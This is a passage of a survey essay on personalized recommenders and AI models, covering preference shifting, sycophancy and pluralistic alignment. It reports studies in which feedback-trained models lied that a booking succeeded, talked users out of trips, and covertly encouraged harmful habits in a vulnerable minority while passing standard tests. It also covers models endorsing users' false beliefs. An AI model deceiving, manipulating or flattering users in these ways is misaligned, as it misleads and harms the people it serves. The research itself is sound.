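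Dean and Morgenstern study what happens to a recommender when liking something makes a person like it more. Their model suits factor models well, because a user's rating is again the dot product of two lists. If p is the user's list and q is the item's, then after the user sees the item,

new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q.

Here η sets how impressionable the user is, and the model rescales p to length 1 after every step. A positive rating moves the user towards the item, and a negative one moves the user away from it.

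Suppose η is 0.1 and a user first rates an item 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the system keeps showing that item, the rating climbs to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. An item first rated −0.5 would fall to −0.97 after twenty showings.

In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the system can easily earn high ratings by picking anything the user mildly likes and repeating it until the user loves it. High ratings therefore don't show that the system found what suited the user in the first place. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge that people also get bored, which their model leaves out.

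They propose that the system instead aim to keep the user's tastes roughly where they began. If a user's taste lies between two items, alternating them makes their sideways pulls on that taste cancel. With varied enough items, the method can hold a user's tastes nearly still while showing things the user likes. But it first has to learn those tastes, and in this model every question shifts them a little. PReF's 15 opening comparisons could also shift the user's tastes.

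In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) allow for some change in users' preferences, since keeping people exactly as they are is an odd ideal. They train a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before anyone deploys it. They then score the recommender's choices by users' initial preferences and by the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations. They call the changes under random recommendations "natural" shifts, meaning roughly what would happen without the recommender.

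They tested the idea on simulated users, whose preferences drifted towards whatever was convenient to want:

| Scored by | One step at a time | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with both standards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement pleased users most at the time, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the two standards to its goal reversed that but reduced engagement by about 30%. The ranking held when the researchers trained the recommender on their learned model of users instead of the true one.

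The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they say real settings may not do so. For an assistant, the study's procedure is more useful than its result. A developer could score each month's replies using both the user's weights at sign-up and their current weights. A growing gap between the two scores wouldn't prove that the assistant had done harm, but it would be a reason to investigate.

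### Ratings that move towards the prediction

People's stated preferences respond to what a system shows them. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) describes three laboratory experiments testing this. In the first, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some first read that a recommender expected them to rate it 1.5 out of 5, and others read 4.5. Both predictions were invented. People shown the low prediction rated the episode 2.78 on average, compared with 3.48 for those shown the high one and 3.22 for those shown none.

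Users' ratings can drift towards the ratings a recommender predicts for them. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency of a judgment to move towards a number the person has just seen. The effect nearly vanished when the instructions described the recommender as an early test version, so it depends on trust in the system. In the third experiment, which used jokes, ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point the researchers added to or subtracted from a real prediction.

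Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues later found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakened the effect but did not remove it.

These experiments show that a system's prediction can contaminate the data meant to test it. They don't show a lasting change in taste, because people gave each rating within minutes of seeing the prediction. An assistant that doesn't display its scores also gives users no number to adjust their ratings towards, though a label such as "chosen for you" might have a similar effect.

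### What feeds do to opinions

Measuring lasting change requires longer experiments, and the largest ones concern social media. During the 2020 US election, researchers moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes and polarization didn't detectably change.

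In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and varied how partisan its suggestions were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, the effects on opinion were small or undetectable. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

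A third experiment suggests that switching an algorithm off may not reveal how it has already changed users' opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 4,965 American users of X spent about seven weeks in 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people already on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

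Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this asymmetry to users' behaviour. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. Another possible reason is that the two groups differed from the start, since the chronological users were the 24% who were not on the default feed.

Neither switch affected party identification or hostility toward the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities.

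The experiment measured one platform's choice of content, so it doesn't show what personalization does in general. But if early exposure has lasting effects, finding no change after resetting a long-standing user's weights to zero would not show that the weights had never had an effect. Tests of an assistant therefore have to include new users.

We can't tell from the feed experiments whether an assistant would influence people more or less than a feed does. It might have more influence because it answers each person's objections and writes all the text it shows them, or less because much of its work is on code and emails, where there is little opinion to shift.

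### Training on feedback from susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied language models directly, though with simulated users. They repeatedly trained small, safety-trained models on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The settings included emotional support, advice on risky decisions, and travel booking with a tool that always failed.

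In the booking setting, users gave poor feedback when the model admitted that the booking had failed. Training led the model to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip. The second tactic is a clear case of preference shaping, because the model couldn't provide the trip and instead won approval by making the user want it less. These conversations lasted two turns, so the incentive can arise even in short conversations. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

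In the support setting, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of harmful habits. Even when those few were only 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background and earlier remarks. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

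The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little in this setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having a second model discard harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, it removed the false claims and left the model steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot than false claims.

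The feedback came from other language models, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough, and they expect the effects to be worse in models fitted to individual users.

Suppose 98% of users score an encouraging but harmful reply at −1 and 2% score it at +1. A pooled reward model without information about the user gives the reply −0.96, so the majority's judgment protects the minority. With personal weights, the reply gets +1 for the people it would hurt. The model in the experiment had to identify these users from context, whereas a factor model would have the information in those users' weights.

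A factor model partly protects users, because their weights cannot favour encouragement over sound advice unless a shared factor separates the two. But a factor that tracks supportive language could separate them unintentionally, and factors have no fixed meaning that a developer could check beforehand.

### Which self should judge

Good advice changes preferences too. A teacher may leave a pupil enjoying proofs, and a therapist may leave a client no longer wanting to drink. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Anyone who objects to preference shaping therefore needs a standard that distinguishes the teacher's influence from the booking assistant's. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible goals for a system and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be practical.

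Judging a system by the user's initial preferences respects what the user asked for, but it can keep people from changing. In one example, a developer fits a personalized reward model to a man called Charlie, then trains a therapy chatbot to maximize it over long conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because if the chatbot has kept Charlie in the same state, he may give the same answers.

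This standard also does not rule out influence. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into a career he later hates.

Judging the system by the user's later preferences allows for growth, but it also means approving any influence that succeeds in changing them. The student who has come to want full solutions scores them at 40 and hints at 15, and these scores would be the same whether the change was good or bad for the student.

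A more cautious standard accepts a system only if every self the user might become is at least as well off as without the system. Which options pass depends on what "without the system" means. If both versions of the student would score working alone at 2 a turn, or 10 in all, then hints and solutions both pass. If the alternative is an ordinary assistant that gives hints, solutions fail, because the initial student scores them at 20 and hints at 25. When the selves disagree strongly, doing nothing is often the only option that passes.

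Under reflective endorsement, the test is whether users approve of the change itself. The student would be asked whether they are glad to have become someone who wants solutions, rather than whether solutions are nice to have. This fits ordinary judgments better than the other standards. Most people are glad of what a good teacher did to their tastes, but few would be glad to learn that an assistant had talked them out of a trip to hide the fact that a booking tool was broken. Carroll and colleagues' mathematics can't yet express such judgments directly, and they suggest extending it so that people can evaluate a move from one set of preferences to another.

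Users may approve of a change in their preferences only because the system influenced them. A developer can reduce this problem by asking users beforehand which changes they would welcome, asking whether they endorse the change after explaining how it came about, and asking again after a few weeks of unsteered replies. If a user endorses the change all three times, there is good reason to consider it legitimate.

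Sometimes a user's old and new answers will conflict. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which request the assistant should follow. In a factor model, the outcome depends on a technical setting, the speed at which new answers outweigh old ones. Faster updating favours the later request, so a developer who sets the speed by predictive accuracy alone will favour one request over the other without meaning to.

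## Personalization and sycophancy

Some users like to be told they are right, and a factor model can learn that preference as easily as a taste for short replies. An assistant that acts on this preference is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with, flatters or defers to the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, counts it as sycophancy when an assistant accepts a user's false statement, confirms a "memory" that its records don't contain, or takes the user's side in moral disputes regardless of the circumstances.

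### Agreement as a shared factor

The network that computes the shared factors reads the prompt as well as the reply, so a factor can measure whether the reply endorses the view in the prompt. The same factor can apply to users with opposing views. A user who writes that rents should be capped and one who writes that they shouldn't may both have a positive weight on agreement, even though each would reject the reply the other prefers. The model will learn this factor if agreement helps predict enough people's choices.

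How much it helps depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply; Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on replies to their own prompts; and Community Alignment. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and judged whether the user's claim was valid. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched those of human labellers on 92% of 299 items.

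| Dataset | Chosen reply agrees more | Both agree equally | Chosen reply agrees less | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People choose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often, but often for good reason. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points on valid factual claims, where agreeing is usually correct. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters leaned most towards agreement when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even when the training data rewards agreement with users who are right, a model may learn to favour agreement in general. A factor learned that way would also raise the score of a reply that endorses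 a mistake.

Personal data may be worse than pooled data in this respect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer replies that affirm it. An assistant that learns from its own users collects this kind of data. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

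### When warmth looks like agreement

A user who has no particular wish for agreement can still end up with a positive weight on it. Suppose a new user answers five questions, and in each one the chosen reply is one point warmer and also one point more agreeing than the other. The factor difference is (1, 1) every time. With the penalty (w₁² + w₂²)/2, the regression maximizes

5 log σ(w₁ + w₂) − (w₁² + w₂²)/2.

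Only the sum of the two weights affects the fit, and for a given sum the penalty is smallest when the weights are equal, so each is about 0.82. The model therefore predicts a 69% chance that this user will prefer whichever of two equally warm replies agrees with them more. If the user wanted only warmth, the true chance is 50%.

More answers of the same kind make the error worse. The question that separates the two tastes pits a warm reply that corrects the user against a cool one that agrees. If the user writes that an essay is ready to submit, the first reply might praise the work that went into it and point out that two claims have no source, and the second might say only "Yes, submit it." For a user who always picks the warmer reply, the estimates change like this:

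| Answers so far | Weight on warmth | Weight on agreement | Predicted preference for agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mixed questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 50 mixed questions | 1.68 | 1.68 | 84% |
| 5 mixed and 1 separating | 1.15 | 0.48 | 62% |
| 5 mixed and 5 separating | 1.63 | 0 | 50% |

PReF's rule for choosing questions would select this pair, because after the five mixed questions the variance of the predicted score gap is 2 for the separating pair and 0.85 for another mixed pair. But the rule works only if warmth and agreement are already separate factors, which requires training data with enough warm corrections and cool endorsements. Such replies may be scarce, since warmth and agreement tend to occur together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showed in 2026 that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

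Written grading instructions can contain the same confusion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic replies. They had Claude Opus write a rubric for each, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

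The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using each rubric or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The effect is small, and 20 values chosen at random did not move the model in a consistent direction. But all 20 hand-picked values moved it toward more inappropriate agreement, by as much as six points for supportiveness, and the average gap was still growing when training stopped. A developer who finds a factor that seems to measure supportiveness should therefore check what it rewards when the user is wrong.

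If a user's answers to the separating questions show that they do want agreement, the estimate is right and better data won't change it. The developer then has to decide whether to act on that weight.

### How optimization amplifies a bias

A small lean towards agreement in the scores can become a large one in the replies. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. As in the formula used earlier for mixing models, optimization multiplies the original model's probability for each reply by exp(k · r) and rescales the results. Here r is the reply's score, and k, the inverse of the penalty β, measures how hard the developer optimizes. Let p be the share of the original model's replies that endorse a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(k · r) over those replies, and m₀ the same average over replies that correct the user. After optimization, the share that endorses the belief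 is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

The share rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. Suppose the original model endorses the false belief 30% of the time, and every endorsement scores one point more than every correction:

| Optimization | Replies that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| k = 1 | 54% |
| k = 2 | 76% |
| Best of 8 | 94% |

Best-of-8 produces such a high share of agreeing replies because it returns a correction only if all eight candidates are corrections. For the user whose taste for warmth was mistaken for a taste for agreement, an agreeing reply scores 0.82 higher than an equally warm correction. With k = 1, this gap raises the share of agreeing replies from 30% to 49%.

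The damage is limited if the original model rarely endorses the false belief. At a starting rate of 1%, k = 1 raises the rate to 2.7% and best-of-8 raises it to 7.7%.

Weak optimization shifts replies toward whichever kind has the higher average score, but strong optimization can reverse that shift if a few replies of the other kind score very high. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 95% of endorsements score 0 and the other 5% score 5. The average endorsement scores 0.25, so weak optimization (k = 0.25) lowers the share of endorsements from 30% to 27%. At k = 1 the share rises to 57%, because each reply is weighted by the exponential of k times its score, which strongly favors the rare high scorers. A test under weak optimization would have suggested that the reward model was safe.

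Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to the annotators' choices. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an endorsement over a correction are positive. It isn't enough for annotators to choose endorsements most of the time. Suppose 60% of people choose the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% choose it in the tenth, where it is outrageous. The log-odds are 0.41 in the nine and −4.6 in the tenth, which average slightly below zero, so corrections get the higher learned score on average.

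They then measured how common a positive gap is. They took factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 endorsements and 64 corrections of the belief for each question, and scored them with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score, meaning a positive gap, on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N made replies more sycophantic as N grew, and on the rest it made them less so.

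### A penalty on agreement

The correction they derive subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise.

In the first example λ is 1, which cancels the one-point advantage and returns the share of endorsements to 30%. The corrected model is the closest to what training without the penalty would have produced, among all models that endorse false beliefs no more often than the original, so it keeps as much as possible of what the reward model got right. The correction only prevents an increase in these endorsements, so a model that was too agreeable before training remains too agreeable.

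Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, though they note that Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in 2024 by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score in best-of-N sampling. To apply the correction, a developer needs a program that detects agreement and a way to tell which prompts contain a false belief. Both will make mistakes that optimization can exploit. For example, a reply might avoid the penalty by never stating that the user is right while leaving out every reason to think the user is wrong.

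In a factor model, the penalty would have to vary between users because the gap depends on each user's weights. If one user's weights give endorsements a two-point advantage and another's give them none, then with k = 1 and a penalty of 1 for both, the first user's false beliefs would still be endorsed 54% of the time, and the second user's only 14%. A single penalty tuned to the average would therefore give less protection to users who are more drawn to agreement.

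### When users' approval is the signal

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a reward that came to favour flattery. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was only part of the cause. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and its early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as writing that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". According to *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the company's account, that signal had been limiting sycophancy.

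Changing the weights on the reward signals can make the combined score favor an endorsement over a correction, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction one point above an endorsement, and the thumbs signal scores it two points below. The correction leads by 0.4 when the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, but trails by 0.2 when the primary signal's share falls to 60%.

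OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". That is a fair argument for personalization. But weights fitted to one person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would give more influence to the signal that caused the sycophancy, and a purely personal score has no primary signal to restrain it. Adding a small personal correction to a pooled score would preserve some of that restraint.

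Users' approval is also a poor guide to whether a reply did them good, because they may well approve of advice that talks them out of, for example, apologizing to a friend. Cheng and colleagues ran controlled studies of sycophantic advice, published in *Science* in 2026 as *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. According to the summary in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), such advice led people to see their own behaviour as more morally right and left them less willing to repair conflicts with others. Kelley and Riedl also cite evidence that people report more trust in models that share their opinions.

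### Profiles and memories in the prompt

No published test appears to have measured sycophancy in a factor model. The available experiments put information about the user into the prompt, so they test in-context personalization.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real histories. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges brought their everyday questions to a chatbot, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The last two columns show the change in percentage points when the model also saw the student's conversations, or a short memory profile distilled from them:

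| Model | Sycophantic without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had far more effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the information it contained. Long text alone can also have an effect. Unrelated synthetic conversations raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the Llama figure is shaky because the researchers discarded more than half of those contexts after the model produced gibberish.

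They also asked the students to rate explanations of ten political topics. Explanations moved towards a student's own politics only when the model had inferred those politics correctly, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A factor model doesn't need to infer a user's politics from the conversation. If one of its factors tracks political slant, the user's weight on that factor already shows which slant they prefer.

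Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the possible causes more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement from 953 synthetic users, and sent them to 14 models with different material in front. They counted only agreement that the facts didn't warrant:

| Material before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in character | +3.53 |
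| The user's profile, then long technical text | +2.42 |
| A long conversation in character, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical text | −1.45 |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to a match between the profile and the message. Users who signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted got more unwarranted agreement to begin with (34%, compared with 14% for the most open users). The profile's effect was almost the same at medium and high stakes. Because the users and their profiles were synthetic, these figures measure how sensitive the models are but give little indication of how often real users encounter the problem.

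*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in a third test. It introduces a benchmark called PRISK and scores 13 models' resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average score was 87 with no user information, 67 with retrieved memories, 31 with a profile and 25 with both.

The drop of 62 points and the rise of seven points measure different things. PRISK's judge compares each reply with a generic one and marks down any drift towards the user's preferences, even though personalization is meant to produce some of that drift. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a reply only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed challenging, which is closer to the meaning of sycophancy. PRISK is better read as evidence that profiles strongly shape what models say, and its figure as an upper limit on the harmful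 part of that influence.

PRISK also tested a simple remedy: having the model consider whether it needs the user information before answering. This largely stopped models from bringing irrelevant personal details into replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that measure rose from 16 to 91. The remedy was less effective against sycophancy. GPT-5.4-mini's resistance to it rose from 20 to 48, still far below its 99.5 without user information. Zewe's MIT News article, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, reports other suggestions from Jain's team, such as flagging replies that agree too much and letting users turn personalization down in long conversations.

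### Advisers, debaters and personas

Personalization can make a reply gentler without making it more compliant. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models the same questions with and without a randomly drawn persona for the user, covering traits such as age, job and personality. A language model then judged which reply showed more of a given quality, so 50% means the persona had no effect. On questions asking for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating 66% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but more accepting of the user's account of the problem only 27% of the time.

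In debates, however, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position 70% of the time after the user said they strongly agreed or disagreed with the model's argument. In ten-round arguments with one model, a persona alone didn't make the model switch sides significantly more often, but rebuttals that drew on the persona's supposed life experience did.

Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, with an adviser using personal details to diagnose problems and a peer using them to avoid conflict. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the role alone, because the advice and debate tasks also differed in subject and judging criteria. Giving models the same question in both roles would be a better test.

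In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the assistant's persona instead of describing the user. They gave two models personas such as enthusiastic, cooperative or cautious, then presented false claims as the user's confident opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along with 15% to 20% of the claims under every persona. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite, which has had lighter alignment training, ranged from 5% when it was told to be sceptical to 50% when it was told to be bold and energetic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a strongly aligned model has a floor that makes customization safe.

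That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Each figure comes from 20 questions, so 15% means three answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. A revised abstract of *The Alignment Floor* describes the work as a case study. More importantly, adding a user profile in PRISK cut the same Claude model's resistance score from 49 to 1. PRISK used different questions and a broader measure, but a model that doesn't become more sycophantic when told to be cheerful may still do so when told what the user believes.

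The studies also differ on which personas are risky. In *The Alignment Floor*, an agreeable persona raised Nova Lite's sycophancy less than personas with any other personality trait. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which tested 275 personas on 13 small models, found that agreeableness does predict sycophancy. The second study is far larger, but both support testing each model directly.

### Preferences trained into a model

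The experiment that comes closest to using a learned reward trained models on the preferences of demographic groups. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers from 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes, into preference pairs. They trained four small models on each group's pairs using direct preference optimization, which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen replies without a separate reward model. The test prompts did not indicate who was asking, so any change had to come from the training.

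Training changed sycophancy in different directions, depending on the group and the measure. Models trained on Republicans' answers became less validating towards people who were in the wrong in all four cases. Those trained on Democrats' answers became more validating in three of the four, but they gave up fewer correct answers when a user challenged them. Averaging the seven measures hid much of this. Nine of the 52 trained models barely changed on average, although each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure. The researchers add that a model may validate someone because it has absorbed a group's moral views, rather than because it is deferring to the person.

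A factor model works differently from all of these. A language model may treat a profile in its prompt as a request to please the user. It doesn't receive the user weights, which under best-of-N only select among replies generated without information about the user. If all eight candidates correct a user's mistake, even a large weight on agreement can't select a reply that endorses it. The percentages from the prompt experiments therefore don't apply to factor models. It still holds that a small amount of information about a person's views can be enough to change an assistant's answers, and that the effect has to be measured separately for each model and each kind of sycophancy.

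### Changing the user's view and nothing else

A direct way to tell whether a model is adapting to a user or flattering them is to change the user's stated view, keep the facts the same and see which parts of the reply change. Suppose someone plans to open a café with fixed costs of $6,000 a month. They expect to sell 1,100 meals a month and earn $4 on each after ingredients, so the café would lose $1,600 a month. One version of the prompt ends "I'm confident this will work", and the other ends "I'm afraid this won't work".

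| Part of the reply | Should it change with the owner's view? |
|---|---|
| Tone | Yes. A worried owner may need more encouragement. |
| Order and emphasis | Somewhat. A confident owner may need to see the costs first. |
| Which facts appear | No. Both owners need to know about the loss. |
| The calculation and the verdict | No. |
| The recommended next step | Only if the view reveals a different goal or tolerance for risk. |

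The test catches a contrarian assistant as well as a flattering one, because in both cases the verdict moves with the owner's mood.

Wang and colleagues ran a version of this in PRISK. When they reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of replies switched to the opposite side. The replies evidently followed the stated preference, which is a fault only where the preference has no bearing on the answer. Someone who asks which of two holidays to book should get a different answer after saying they hate beaches. Similarly, Tolety, Mika and colleagues argue in *Personalization Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* that where a question has a verifiable answer, only the style should vary between users.

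With a factor model, the developer can run the test on the scores before the assistant writes anything. The developer takes two fixed replies, one that reports the café's loss and one that predicts a profit, and scores both under each version of the prompt. The replies and the figures stay the same across versions, so only the stated view can change the gap between the two scores. The test uses the user's complete score, so nobody has to find or name an agreement factor first.

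Suppose two replies are equally warm, the pooled part of the score rates the true reply one point higher, and the reply that matches the owner's view scores one point higher on agreement. For the user with a mistaken weight of 0.82 on agreement, the model predicts a 55% chance of preferring the true reply when the owner is confident and 86% when the owner is worried. With a weight of zero, it predicts 73% in both cases. Scoring the same replies with the pooled model alone shows how much of any swing comes from personalization.

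Sycophancy is harder to detect when a question has no verifiable answer. If a user asks whether to forgive a brother who never repaid a loan, good advice can reasonably depend on how the user feels. Comparing the replies given to users who feel differently can still show what each reply leaves out. If the assistant includes the brother's side of the story when the user leans towards forgiving him but omits it when the user is angry, it is withholding something the angry user needs in order to decide.

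## Pluralistic alignment and the limits to set on personalization

People can reasonably want different advice about an unpaid loan, and checking the facts won't show which of them is right. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values and views differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of it:

- Under Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers, either in a set of replies or in one reply that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
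- Under steerable pluralism, someone specifies a perspective, such as a culture or a school of philosophy, and the model's reply faithfully reflects it.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would.

Suppose 60% of the parents at a school want to ban phones and 40% don't, and a parent asks an assistant what the school should do:

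| Form | What the parent sees | What user weights can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The case for a ban and the case against | Little, since the parent's score may favour a reply that leaves one side out |
| Steerable | The case that fits a given perspective | The perspective itself |
| Distributional | The case for a ban 60% of the time, the case against 40% | A random parent's weights for each reply |

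A per-user reward fits steerable pluralism best, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalized reward models among the methods for it. The fit is imperfect because a person who asks for a Kantian view of phone bans has chosen that perspective, whereas user weights come from past choices and may steer someone towards a view they never asked for.

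If the model used a randomly chosen parent's weights for each reply, its replies would reflect the mix of opinions among the school's parents, provided the parents with weights are representative. This is useful for piloting a survey, but a parent who asked twice could get opposite advice. Sorensen and colleagues add that a common opinion would appear often in the replies even if it were harmful. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) also notes that it is unclear which population to match, and that inequality has often shaped the opinions a survey records.

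Overton pluralism requires replies to include views a user dislikes, but that user's own reward score may not favor such replies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives to everyone. A developer could still use user weights to find the range of views, by grouping users with similar weights and writing a reply for each group. The developer would then have to decide which views are reasonable, because a poor choice gives a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported one.

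### What separate satisfaction leaves open

Suppose two users ask whether a vaccine causes a disease, hoping for opposite answers, and each gets the answer they want. At least one answer is wrong, but neither user's personal score reflects the error, because each score measures only what that user prefers.

Personal scores also leave out the preferences of everyone except the user. A landlord may prefer a letter that frightens a tenant into giving up a legal right. The score w·φ uses only the landlord's weights, so a reward model that fits the user perfectly can still favor responses that seriously harm a third party.

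Some choices have a single outcome that people have to share. Suppose a factor model knows exactly how much three residents like three plans for an empty lot:

| | Playground | Market | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Cal | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 4 |

A majority vote picks the playground, the highest total score picks the market, and prioritizing the least satisfied resident picks the garden. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences doesn't determine which rule is fair, and it may not determine which option a rule picks. Adding ten points to all of Cal's scores doesn't change any prediction about his choices, but the lowest scores for the three options become 6, 5 and 4, so prioritizing the least satisfied resident now picks the playground.

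*LIVS* (2025), a dataset of people's judgments about images of public spaces, reports that roughly half of its comparisons were neutral. It takes this as a sign of persistent tensions that no single, fixed alignment can resolve, though some of the neutral answers may just mean that people didn't mind either way.

Personal scores can inform a collective decision. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system by Bakker and colleagues that used an individual reward model to predict which statements each person would prefer. To write a consensus statement, the system combined these predictions using a social welfare function, a rule that someone still had to choose.

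### The case for fitting the individual

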